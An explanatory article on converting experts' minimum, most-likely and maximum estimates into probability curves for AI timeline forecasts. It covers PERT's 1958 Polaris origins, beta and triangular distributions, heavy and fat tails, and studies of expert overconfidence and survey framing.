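# Turning expert ranges into probability distributions for AI timeline forecasts: PERT, beta and heavy tails

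## What are timeline forecasts, three-point estimates and heavy tails?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. A takeoff forecast covers the period between two such levels, for example from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive work to when it could automate all of it. Forecasters estimate both using models with inputs such as how much computing power a capability will take, how fast algorithms improve and how much progress extra research produces. Many of these inputs have no data set, so the modeller may have only an expert's three-point estimate, which consists of a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum.

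To draw random values based on an expert's three numbers, a simulation needs a probability distribution, a rule that spreads probability over all the possible values. One common choice is the PERT distribution, a smooth curve with a single peak that gives zero probability to anything below the expert's minimum or above the maximum. It takes a little probability theory to ask precisely whether such a curve can represent uncertainty with a heavy tail, where very late dates keep a meaningful share of the probability.

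### What the forecasts predict

Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events, so a distribution over dates means little unless the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The review also distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

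It is easier to see where judgement enters in takeoff models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treated the time from 20% to 100% automation as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the factor by which "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) must grow. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight plausible. He estimated that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow at an average speed of about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years. At that speed, the ends of his range would give two years and sixteen.

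The estimated speed of algorithmic progress was hardly more certain. Most measurements in specific domains showed algorithms doubling in quality every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years for the relevant algorithms and noted that a more aggressive assumption would bring his timelines forward by two to five years. He also estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality. He fitted that figure to historical data with "massive uncertainty" and to a "shaky estimate" of how fast spending had grown.

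Later models use more data but still rely on guesses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases some parameters on measurements and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". One input is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, and the forecasters must decide what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his median for that requirement from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures these horizons, one hard-to-measure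 parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

### Reading a probability curve

Let X be the number of years until some AI milestone. The density, f(x), is the height of the probability curve at x. The probability that X falls between two values is the area under the curve between them, not the height, and the total area is 1. The mode is the value where the density peaks, which is the natural way to interpret an expert's "most likely value". A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile, so it splits the area in half. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability.

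On a symmetric, single-peaked curve, the mode, median and mean (where it exists) are equal. They usually differ on a right-skewed curve, which has a longer tail towards high values. For example, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a positive quantity is normally distributed, with a median of 10 years and a 90% quantile of 33.2 years has a mode of 4.2 years and a mean of 15.5. A few very late outcomes raise the mean, but how late they are doesn't affect the median. The mode is low because the probability on the late side is spread thinly over many years. The milestone has only a 17% chance of arriving by the mode, its "most likely" date, so a modeller who treats an expert's most likely value as a median changes the forecast considerably.

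Published forecasts have this lopsided shape. Davidson's simulations gave a takeoff of 0.8 years at the 10% quantile, 2.9 at the median, 12.5 at the 90% quantile and 28 at the 99%. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Lifland put the 10% quantile for full coding automation in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% quantile in 2085. His 10% quantile is five years before the median, while his 90% quantile is more than fifty years after it.

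The survival probability and the hazard rate describe the late side directly. The survival probability, S(x), is the probability that X exceeds x. The hazard rate, h(x) = f(x)/S(x), is the density divided by the survival probability. For a timeline, it is the chance per year that the milestone arrives at time x, given that it has not arrived yet.

### Thin, heavy and fat tails

A bounded distribution gives zero probability to everything outside a finite range, so its survival probability is exactly zero after some date. For an unbounded distribution, the survival probability approaches zero but never reaches it, and how fast it falls depends on the distribution.

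Tails are usually classified by comparison with the exponential distribution. Its hazard rate is constant, so for a forecaster who holds it, another year without the event doesn't change the probability for the next year. A distribution is thin-tailed (or light-tailed) if its survival probability S(x) falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if S(x) falls more slowly than every exponential curve. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives the exact condition for a heavy tail, which is that e^(tx)S(x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Every bounded distribution fails this condition, so it is light-tailed whatever its shape within the range.

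Some heavy tails fall as a power of x. The Pareto distribution is the standard example, with S(x) = (m/x)^α above a minimum value m. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) defines the general class, which mathematicians call regularly varying, as x^(−α) times a factor that barely changes at large x. The lognormal has a heavy tail but is not in this class. We can reserve "fat" for tails that fall as a power and use "heavy" for the wider group.

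The table compares four curves, each with a median of 10 years and a 90% quantile of 33.2 years.

| Curve | Later than 50 years | Later than 100 years | Later than 200 years | Hazard rate at 10 years | Hazard rate at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin) | 1.4% | 1 in 3 million | under 1 in 10^25 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Exponential (yardstick) | 3.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6.9% | 6.9% |
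| Lognormal (heavy) | 4.3% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,400 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Pareto (heavy and fat) | 5.8% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 110 | 13.4% | 1.3% |

At 50 years the four answers lie within a factor of about four. At 100 years the normal and the Pareto differ by a factor of more than 60,000. The 100-year mark sits almost five standard deviations above the mean of this normal curve, and *Extreme proxies for causal identification* treats the normal as "essentially bounded" for just this reason, since even a million draws will probably include none beyond five. (The normal curve also puts 29% of its probability before today, which is a separate defect.)

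Heavy and fat tails differ in how the chance of further delay changes as the waiting time doubles. On the fat-tailed Pareto curve, a milestone not reached by year 50 has a 39% chance of still being unreached at year 100, and one unreached at year 100 has the same 39% chance of being unreached at year 200. On the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed, those chances are 16% and 10%.

The hazard columns help a forecaster judge tail weight by showing how the chance that the milestone arrives in the next year changes as the wait gets longer. Under the normal curve, that chance rises from about 4% after 10 years without the milestone to about 25% after 100. Under the lognormal and the Pareto, it is small after 100 years, because so long a wait is evidence of a serious obstacle. That is roughly what anyone who thinks a missing ingredient could stall AI for decades believes.

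Sources define "heavy-tailed" differently, so the same distribution can be heavy-tailed in one source and not in another. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) lists several non-equivalent definitions, including a decreasing hazard rate, infinite variance and regular variation. The lognormal is heavy-tailed under some definitions but not under others, such as the first two, because its hazard rate rises before it falls and its variance is finite. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) sets the boundary between "thin" and "fat" at the subexponential class, which includes the lognormal.

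*Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) places power-law tails within the subexponential class, which is part of the heavy-tailed class. When two independent quantities share a subexponential distribution, the chance that their sum exceeds a very high value is about twice the chance that a given one of them does. A very large sum nearly always comes from one very large value. If the durations of two steps toward a milestone behave this way, an extreme delay will usually mean that one step took extremely long while the other took an ordinary time.

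### Width, skew and tail weight

Width, skew and heavy tails are separate properties, though people often confuse them, and a distribution can have any one without the others. A flat distribution from 0 to 1,000 years is extremely wide, but it has no skew and gives no probability to anything past year 1,000. A triangular distribution that rises linearly from 2 years to a peak at 5, then falls linearly to 30, is strongly skewed but has no tail beyond year 30. Student's t distribution is symmetric and has heavy tails on both sides.

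A distribution can have a heavy tail and still cover a narrow range. A lognormal with a median of 10 years and 80% of its probability between 8.8 and 11.4 years is formally heavy-tailed, but its chance of exceeding 50 years is negligible. This is possible because the definition depends on how the tail behaves as the wait grows without limit, and doesn't determine how much probability lies past a date that matters to a planner. A flat distribution from 0 to 100 years is thin-tailed by definition, yet it gives a 50% chance of a wait longer than 50 years, compared with 5.8% for the heavy-tailed Pareto in the table. A forecaster who asks for "heavier tails" may therefore want a wider range, and should find out which before changing the curve.

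### Events that may never happen

Each of these curves has a total area of 1 over finite dates, so it treats the milestone as certain to arrive eventually. That is a strong claim for an AI milestone, because governments might ban the work for good, a catastrophe might end it, or the capability might prove unattainable. A modeller can instead assign some probability to "never". If that probability is 20% and the lognormal with the 10-year median describes the remaining 80%, the overall median moves out to 13.5 years. The 90% quantile no longer exists, because the survival probability levels off at 20% and never reaches 10%. With a heavy tail alone, the survival probability falls slowly but still approaches zero.

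Forecasters often assume that the event happens by some date. Davidson's takeoff figures cover only the simulated futures in which AI reaches full automation by 2100, so even his 99% quantile of 28 years leaves out the futures in which it doesn't. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to supply the probability that AI reaches full automation by 2100.

### Three numbers, many curves

Suppose an expert gives a minimum of 2 years, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 30. Even if the modeller treats the minimum and maximum as hard limits and allows only a single peak, at 5, infinitely many curves fit. A curve concentrated tightly around 5 puts almost no probability beyond 20 years. The triangular distribution puts 14% there. A curve that is very low before 5 and almost flat from 5 to 30 puts close to 40% there, which is the most that a single peak at 5 allows. The median of a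 curve that fits can be anywhere between about 3.5 and 17.5 years. If by "maximum" the expert meant a value that the true one will probably not exceed, there is also some probability beyond 30, and the three estimates don't determine how it is spread.

More evidence would settle the middle of the curve before the tail. Measurements of recent progress help show whether a typical value is 5 years or 10, but they help much less in deciding whether the chance of a century's delay is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 44. That estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

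The fast end has the same weakness, as the AI Futures forecasters found in autumn 2026. In August, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred a speed-up of that size from a new METR assessment of Anthropic. They now think a system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029. The 1.7 is itself an estimate built on METR's rough guesses, and an event with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't show that the model was wrong. But nobody in August had the data to distinguish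 a 4% chance from a 15% one.

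## How does a PERT distribution turn three numbers into a curve?

Infinitely many curves fit one three-point estimate, so any method that returns a single curve has to add assumptions. The PERT distribution assumes that the curve belongs to the beta family, a flexible group of bounded distributions, and that the most likely value has four times the weight of either extreme in the mean. Both assumptions come from a 1958 US Navy scheduling project, whose developers admitted that they had little evidence for them.

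### A scheduling method for the Polaris missile

In January 1958 the Navy's Special Projects Office formed a team with the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed's missile division to find a better way of tracking the Polaris missile programme. The office published the team's method that July in *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). PERT takes its name from the initials of the first four words of that title, though they later came to stand for "Program Evaluation and Review Technique".

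Like AI forecasters, the team had few past cases to estimate from, because research projects are new by definition. It drew the programme as a network of tasks, which it thought might link 5,000 events or more, and proposed asking the engineers responsible for each task for three estimates of how long it would take. The optimistic estimate was a duration they should have "practically no hope" of beating. The likely estimate was the mode. The pessimistic estimate was a duration that one in a hundred similar tasks might need, excluding "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes.

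The team wanted only a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) from these three durations. It added up the means and the variances along the longest path through the network and treated the finishing date as normally distributed. It justified this by the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities is roughly normal even when the individual quantities are not. The team used each task's curve only to get that task's mean and variance, and the curve's exact tail hardly mattered once many tasks were summed. A modeller who draws an AI timeline straight from a PERT curve uses the whole curve, including the tail, so its exact shape matters more than it did for the Navy.

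PERT spread quickly. Ellwein (1966), in *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions*, describes a programme with 250 prime contractors and more than 9,000 subcontractors, and reports that the Navy credited PERT with making Polaris ready for combat nearly two years early. By then the Department of Defense required its major contractors to use the method. But a network chart that shows which delays matter would help a project manager whatever distribution it used, so PERT's success is not evidence that its curve is right.

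### From one sixth of the range to a weight of four

The team began with the spread. For a single-peaked distribution, it reasoned, the standard deviation is roughly one sixth of the range. (A normal curve has 99.7% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean, a band six standard deviations wide.)

The mean was harder to estimate. The team did not want to use the likely duration, because it expected tasks to run over that figure more often than under it. In many of the estimates it had collected, the likely duration was closer to the optimistic end than to the pessimistic one, which suggested a longer tail on the late side.

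It therefore assumed a beta distribution that ends at the optimistic and pessimistic durations, peaks at the likely one and has a standard deviation of one sixth of the range. Those conditions determine a single curve, but finding it means solving a cubic equation for every task. To save the work, the team solved the equation for a few positions of the mode and looked for a pattern. Let r be the position of the mode as a share of the range, so that r = 0 at the minimum and r = 1/2 halfway. The exact mean, also as a share of the range, came out at 0.205 for r = 0, 0.323 for r = 1/4 and 0.5 for r = 1/2. The straight line (1 + 4r)/6 gives 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, which the team judged accurate enough. In the original units, with minimum a, mode b and maximum c, the line becomes the familiar formula:

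mean = (a + 4b + c)/6

The 4 in the formula began as the slope of a convenient approximation. The team also explained it more intuitively, as placing the mean one third of the way from the mode to the midpoint of the range. They considered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth might be better, concluded that a third "seems reasonable", and planned to leave the fraction adjustable in their computer program. The Navy Special Projects Office wrote that the choice of the beta family was "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking".

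These caveats were lost as the method spread. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues presented it to a wider readership in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959), and analysts kept asking where its claims about task durations came from. Charles Clark, a co-author, replied in a two-page letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962), conceding that the analytic details of the earlier paper were "not written by a mathematician" and confused many readers. Later writers often cite this letter as the source of the formula, although it was already in the 1958 report.

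### The modern PERT distribution

In 1963 R. M. Van Slyke proposed Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to the Navy's method, which used no random draws, according to Sullivan and Hayya's *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978). A computer would pick a random duration for every task, find the longest path, and repeat this many times. That requires a complete distribution for each task. The PERT distribution in today's simulation software supplies one by keeping the Navy's formula for the mean and dropping the rule that the standard deviation is one sixth of the range.

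The derivation takes a few lines. First rescale the quantity x to run from 0 to 1, using z = (x − a)/(c − a). A beta distribution has a density proportional to

z^(p−1) × (1 − z)^(q−1)

where p and q are its shape parameters. A higher p makes the curve hug the minimum less closely, and a higher q makes it die away sooner before the maximum. If both exceed 1, the curve has a single peak at (p − 1)/(p + q − 2). Its mean is p/(p + q).

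The expert's most likely value fixes the peak at r = (b − a)/(c − a). That is one equation for two unknowns, so the sum p + q is still free. PERT sets the sum to 6. The peak equation then reads (p − 1)/4 = r, and the shape parameters follow:

p = 1 + 4(b − a)/(c − a)

q = 1 + 4(c − b)/(c − a)

The mean on the 0-to-1 scale is p/6, or (1 + 4r)/6, which is exactly the Navy's straight line. Stretched back to the expert's range, it is (a + 4b + c)/6. The variance of any beta distribution on a range of length c − a is (c − a)² × pq/[(p + q)²(p + q + 1)]. With a sum of 6, this simplifies to

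variance = (mean − a)(c − mean)/7

One can also solve for the shape parameters p and q from the formula for the mean. For every lopsided estimate, they add up to 6. For a symmetric estimate, the formula doesn't determine them, because every symmetric curve has its mean at the midpoint. PERT uses p = q = 3 there, which keeps the sum at 6.

The two versions therefore give different spreads. In the modern distribution, the standard deviation depends on the mode, and is about 1/5.3 of the range when the mode is in the middle and about 1/7.1 when it is at either end. It equals one sixth only when the mode is about 15% of the range from either end. A modeller who quotes the one-sixth rule while sampling from a PERT distribution in software is mixing two slightly different curves.

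### An estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years

Suppose an expert says that an AI milestone is at least 2 years away, most likely 12, and at most 42. The range is 40 years and the mode lies a quarter of the way along it, so p = 1 + 4 × 10/40 = 2 and q = 1 + 4 × 30/40 = 4. The density on the 0-to-1 scale is 20z(1 − z)³. Integrating it from z up to 1 gives the survival probability:

S(x) = (1 − z)⁴(1 + 4z), with z = (x − 2)/40

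For 30 years, z is 0.7, and the survival probability is 0.3⁴ × 3.8, or 3.1%.

The mean is (2 + 48 + 42)/6 = 15.3 years. The variance is 13.3 × 26.7/7, or 50.8, so the standard deviation is 7.1 years. The median is about 14.6 years, and the milestone has a 37% chance of arriving by year 12, the "most likely" date.

The curve gives late dates less probability than you might expect from the expert's numbers. The 95% quantile is 28.3 years and the 99% quantile is 33.1, so the last nine years of the range hold only 1% of the probability. An engineer on the Polaris programme who gave 42 as a pessimistic duration would have meant that about one task in a hundred might take that long, but the curve reaches that probability at 33.1 years, nine years earlier.

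The 1958 report graphs a curve whose mode is a quarter of the way along the range, so the original curve for these proportions is known. Its shape parameters are about 2.2 and 4.7, its mean is 14.9 years and its standard deviation is 6.7 years. It gives a 2.0% chance of more than 30 years, and a 0.3% chance of a value in the top fifth of the range, which is about half the modern figure. Its mean differs from the modern curve's by five months, and its standard deviation by about as much, which is trivial for a schedule built from many tasks. The difference between the curves matters more to a forecaster who cares about the chance of a very late date.

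### What the weight of four assumes

PERT uses the same weight of 4 for every expert and every quantity, and this weight determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around the mode. Two experts who give the same three numbers therefore get the same distribution, even if one is confident that the answer is close to 12 years and the other thinks 12 is barely more likely than 20 or 25.

The modified PERT distribution makes that weight a fourth input, w. Its shape parameters are 1 + wr and 1 + w(1 − r), its mean is (a + wb + c)/(w + 2), and the 7 in the variance formula becomes w + 3. A weight of zero gives a flat distribution over the range, and as the weight grows, the curve narrows to a spike at the mode. Modellers who want more probability near the extremes usually choose a weight between 2 and 3.5.

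The Navy team's alternatives, placing the mean halfway or a quarter of the way from the mode to the midpoint, correspond to weights of 2 and 6 respectively. The table shows the effect of these weights on the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years.

| Weight on the mode | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Later than 30 years | Later than 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 22.0 | 11.5 | 30% | 20% |
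| 2 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| 4 (standard PERT) | 15.3 | 7.1 | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 1.1% | 0.14% |

Changing the weight from 2 to 6 moves the mean by only two and a half years, which explains why the Navy team could choose a weight by opinion. The same change alters the chance of a wait longer than 30 years by a factor of eight, and the chance of one longer than 34 years by a factor of more than twenty. A modeller who accepts the default weight of 4 is therefore also choosing how likely long waits are, based on a judgement the Navy team made about means.

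Because PERT gives the mode a fixed weight, the late end of the curve gets thinner as the mode moves towards the minimum. Near the maximum, the survival probability is roughly proportional to the distance to the maximum raised to the power q. In the example q is 4, so halving the distance to year 42 cuts the remaining probability about sixteenfold. As the mode approaches the minimum, q rises towards 5. With the mode exactly at the minimum, the top fifth of the range has 0.03% of the probability. An expert who gives an early mode and a very late maximum probably means to warn of a long delay, but PERT gives that delay almost no probability.

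### The triangular distribution

The triangular distribution takes the same three numbers and joins them with straight lines, with a peak of height 2/(c − a) at the mode. Its mean is the plain average, (a + b + c)/3, and beyond the mode its survival probability is

S(x) = (c − x)²/[(c − a)(c − b)]

For 30 years in the example, that is 12²/(40 × 30), or 12%, about four times the PERT figure.

| Estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years | PERT | Triangular |
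|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3 years | 18.7 years |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 years | 8.5 years |
| 10% quantile | 6.5 years | 8.3 years |
| Median | 14.6 years | 17.5 years |
| 95% quantile | 28.3 years | 34.3 years |
| 99% quantile | 33.1 years | 38.5 years |
| Later than 30 years | 3.1% | 12% |
| Later than 34 years | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| Later than 38 years | 0.05% | 1.3% |

The triangular and PERT curves peak at almost the same height, about 5% per year, and differ mainly in how they fall after the peak. There, the triangular distribution's survival probability (the chance that the event happens after a given date) is proportional to the square of the time left until the maximum estimate. Halving that time therefore divides the probability by four, compared with roughly sixteen for PERT.

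Switching to a triangular distribution to get a thicker late tail also shifts the centre of the forecast. The median moves from 14.6 to 17.5 years, and the 10% quantile moves almost two years later. The triangular mean is more sensitive to the extremes because it gives each of them as much weight as the mode. If the expert raises the maximum by six years, the PERT mean rises by one year and the triangular mean by two. Experts usually know less about the maximum than about the most likely value, which is the standard argument for preferring PERT. That argument is about the mean, so a modeller can accept it and still find PERT's late tail too thin.

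The triangular distribution is still used because it is simple. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, applies it to a house-building schedule, with estimates such as 3, 4 and 6 days for installing drywall. With one fixed duration per task, the schedule had the house finished on 10 February. The simulation with triangular distributions gave an expected date of 25 February and only about a 7% chance of finishing by the 10th. Modellers who want to control how concentrated the distribution is can use the four-parameter extension that van Dorp and Kotz published in 2002, which includes the triangular and flat distributions as special cases.

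### Early and later criticism

Engineers and statisticians questioned PERT's assumptions almost at once. Murray singled out the beta distribution, the one-sixth rule and the use of the central limit theorem in *Consideration of PERT assumptions* (1963). The best-known analysis is MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), which separated three possible sources of error for a single task: the true distribution may not be a beta, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation are approximate, and the three estimates may be imprecise.

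Sullivan and Hayya report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec found errors of up to 33% in the mean and 17% in the standard deviation in extreme cases, and less than 5% or 10% in realistic ones. The extreme figures can be reconstructed if the percentages are shares of the range. When the mode is at the minimum, the formula puts the mean one sixth of the way along the range, but an almost flat curve with the same mode has its mean near the middle, a third of the range further on. When nearly all the probability is close to a single point, the standard deviation is near zero, but the one-sixth rule sets it at a sixth of the range, an error of about 17%.

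The possible error is smaller for the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. Single-peaked beta curves with those ends and that mode have means between 12 and 22 years, so the PERT mean of 15.3 can be wrong by at most 6.7 years, provided the true distribution is such a curve and the three numbers are right. An error of 5% to 10% of the range would be two to four years. A project planner might well accept that, but these figures don't show that the tail is accurate.

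Another objection was that the two Navy formulas are usually inconsistent with each other. A beta curve can have a mean of exactly (a + 4b + c)/6 and a standard deviation of exactly one sixth of the range only if its mode is in the middle or about 15% of the way in from one end. Each of those positions has a fixed degree of skew. *The Estimation of the Mean and Variance of a “PERT” Activity Time* (1965) criticised this implicit fixed skew as inconsistent and proposed a method that uses the mean as one of the three estimates and lets them determine the skew. The modern distribution avoids the contradiction by dropping the one-sixth rule, but its fixed weight still ties the skew to the position of the mode.

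The choice of the beta family has never had much support beyond convenience. Perry and Greig noted in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* (1975) that there is no prior reason for a duration to follow a beta distribution, and they offered formulas that depend less on which family is used. *Another Look at the PERT Assumptions* used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information beyond the stated constraints. This produced a truncated normal, a normal curve with its ends cut off, which is bounded like the beta.

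Other critics accepted the beta family but tested the approximations used with it. Keefer and Bodily (1983) used several three-point methods to estimate the means and variances of a set of beta distributions. The PERT and triangular approximations did poorly, while a simple formula adapted from earlier work by Pearson and Tukey did much better. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* reported approximations several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's, and argued that people can supply their inputs more reliably than a minimum, a mode and a maximum. The accuracy claim assumes that the inputs are correct, which is optimistic for a date decades away. Still, the comparison shows that a mode and two endpoints summarise even a well-behaved curve poorly.

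*Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* (Khan, Bickel and Hammond, 2023), the most recent study of the two, compared each with other distributions that share its endpoints and mode, and likewise judged the errors significant. It also found that distributions built around a median tend to fit better than those built around a mode. This matters for timelines because a most likely value can be confused with a median. If the expert who said "12 years" meant an even chance of arrival by then, PERT lowers that chance from 50% to 37% and moves the median two and a half years later. The triangular distribution lowers it to 25% and moves the median five and a half years later.

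## What do experts mean by a minimum and a maximum, and how often are they wrong?

The PERT formulas treat the minimum and the maximum as the exact limits of what can happen. But an expert who gives 42 years as a maximum may mean that the milestone has a 5% chance of taking longer, or may be giving the worst case that came to mind. Each meaning requires a different curve. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is also a problem. In experiments, people usually give ranges that are too narrow, however the question defines the end points.

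### Three readings of a maximum

Some quantities have hard limits. A share of tasks cannot exceed 100%, and a wait cannot be shorter than zero. But a wait has no natural upper limit, so an expert who means 42 years as a hard limit is claiming to be certain that the milestone will arrive by then, which few people would claim about AI on reflection.

The expert may instead mean a quantile, such as a date with a 5% or 10% chance that the milestone comes later. The Polaris team's pessimistic duration was roughly a 99% quantile.

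On the loosest reading, a maximum is the date when the milestone would arrive in the worst case the expert pictured, such as a long chip shortage. That date has no probability attached, and it doesn't account for obstacles the expert did not think of.

The table applies these readings to the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. Each row keeps the minimum, the mode and the standard weight of 4, and moves the upper end of the PERT curve until the probability beyond year 42 matches that row's reading. The last row assumes, for illustration, that one outcome in five is worse than the worst case the expert pictured.

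| Meaning of "at most 42 years" | Later than 42 years | End of the curve | Median | Mean | Later than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0 | 42 years | 14.6 years | 15.3 years | 0 |
| 95% quantile | 5% | 71 years | 18.3 years | 20.2 years | 1.3% |
| 90% quantile | 10% | 85 years | 20.1 years | 22.6 years | 4.2% |
| Worst case pictured | 20% | 114 years | 23.9 years | 27.4 years | 12% |

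Interpreting the expert's words differently moves the median by up to nine years, about three times as much as switching from PERT to a triangular distribution. The expert's words are the same in every row, so a modeller who never asked what "at most" meant can't tell which row to use.

The minimum is ambiguous in the same way, but there is less room to correct it because the curve can't start earlier than today. Suppose the expert meant 2 years as a 5% quantile. A standard PERT curve from today to year 42, with its peak still at 12, gives the first two years a probability of only 1.4%. Even a flat curve over that range gives them only 4.8%. To match the 5%, a modeller therefore needs a curve with a different shape.

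### How often stated ranges miss

Alpert and Raiffa ran the classic experiment, which they wrote up in 1969 and published in 1982 as *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*. They asked several hundred Harvard business students to estimate almanac-style quantities with known answers. The students gave quantiles that included the 1% and 99%, so 2% of the true values should have fallen outside that range. In the groups that went on to receive training, about a third fell outside at first, and about a fifth still did on new questions after the students had seen their results.

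Another group had to give a "minimum" and "maximum" with no probability attached, as experts do for a three-point estimate. Nearly half of the true values fell outside these ranges, so PERT curves with those endpoints would have given them zero probability.

People's overconfidence comes partly from how they construct a range. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared several ways of asking general-knowledge questions. Some participants gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave the low and high ends as separate judgements, and some also gave a median. Participants who gave a single range were the most overconfident, and asking separate questions reduced the overconfidence. One explanation is that each new question prompts people to search their memory for more evidence, while a single range tends to stay close to the first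 number they thought of.

Soll and Klayman found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. On a normal curve, a range 40% as wide as the one needed to contain 80% of the answers would contain about 39% of them. The degree of overconfidence varied a good deal between subjects and formats, so widening every expert's range by a fixed factor measured on almanac questions may not suit AI dates.

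### What a better question can repair

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step question on working scientists. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. In the usual three-point version, the interviewer sets the confidence level beforehand.

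The three studies had 21, 24 and 34 participants. The first two asked epidemiologists and public health experts to predict rates of infectious disease, and the third asked ecologists and biologists about populations of marine invertebrates. After the researchers converted all the ranges to 80% intervals, the intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. That is much better than in the earlier experiments, but the intervals still missed 32% of the values instead of the intended 20%. The four-step method did better than the three-point version, although with so few experts the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

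The fourth step has a second advantage for a PERT modeller, which is that it shows how to read the limits. If the expert is 60% confident in the range from 2 to 42 years, then 2 and 42 are not hard limits. A common way to convert such a range to 80% is to stretch each side by a factor of 80/60. The upper limit moves from 42 to 52 years from now. The lower limit moves from 2 years from now to 1.3 years ago, which is impossible for a milestone that has not happened. The modeller has to cut the range off at zero and still has to decide how much probability to give the next two years.

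The participants in these experiments also had an advantage over AI forecasters, because they were judging familiar kinds of quantity and their answers could be checked soon afterwards. Nobody has yet run the same test on dates decades away.

### How surveys ask AI researchers for dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers don't use the word "maximum". AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers since 2016, asks about each milestone in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name the year by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will be feasible by certain years. Either way, respondents give points on a probability curve, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what an end point means.

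A person with a settled probability curve in mind would give consistent answers whether asked for years or for probabilities, but the two halves of the 2023 survey's sample gave different forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers, including those for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who named years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Those who gave probabilities had medians of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The date with a 50% chance was therefore 20 years away in the first group and 40 in the second.

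The gap was also large for a single occupation, retail salesperson. Respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 at 50%. Only about 15% of those who named years chose 2043 or later as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

In a three-point estimate, as in the fixed-probabilities framing, experts name dates rather than say how likely arrival is by a given year, but the dates have no stated probabilities. If the framing effect carries over, three-point estimates will tend to be earlier than the same experts' answers about fixed years would imply. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the earlier dates aren't necessarily wrong.

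The definition of the milestone matters even more. AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. In the fourth round of the survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the even-odds date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. These figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

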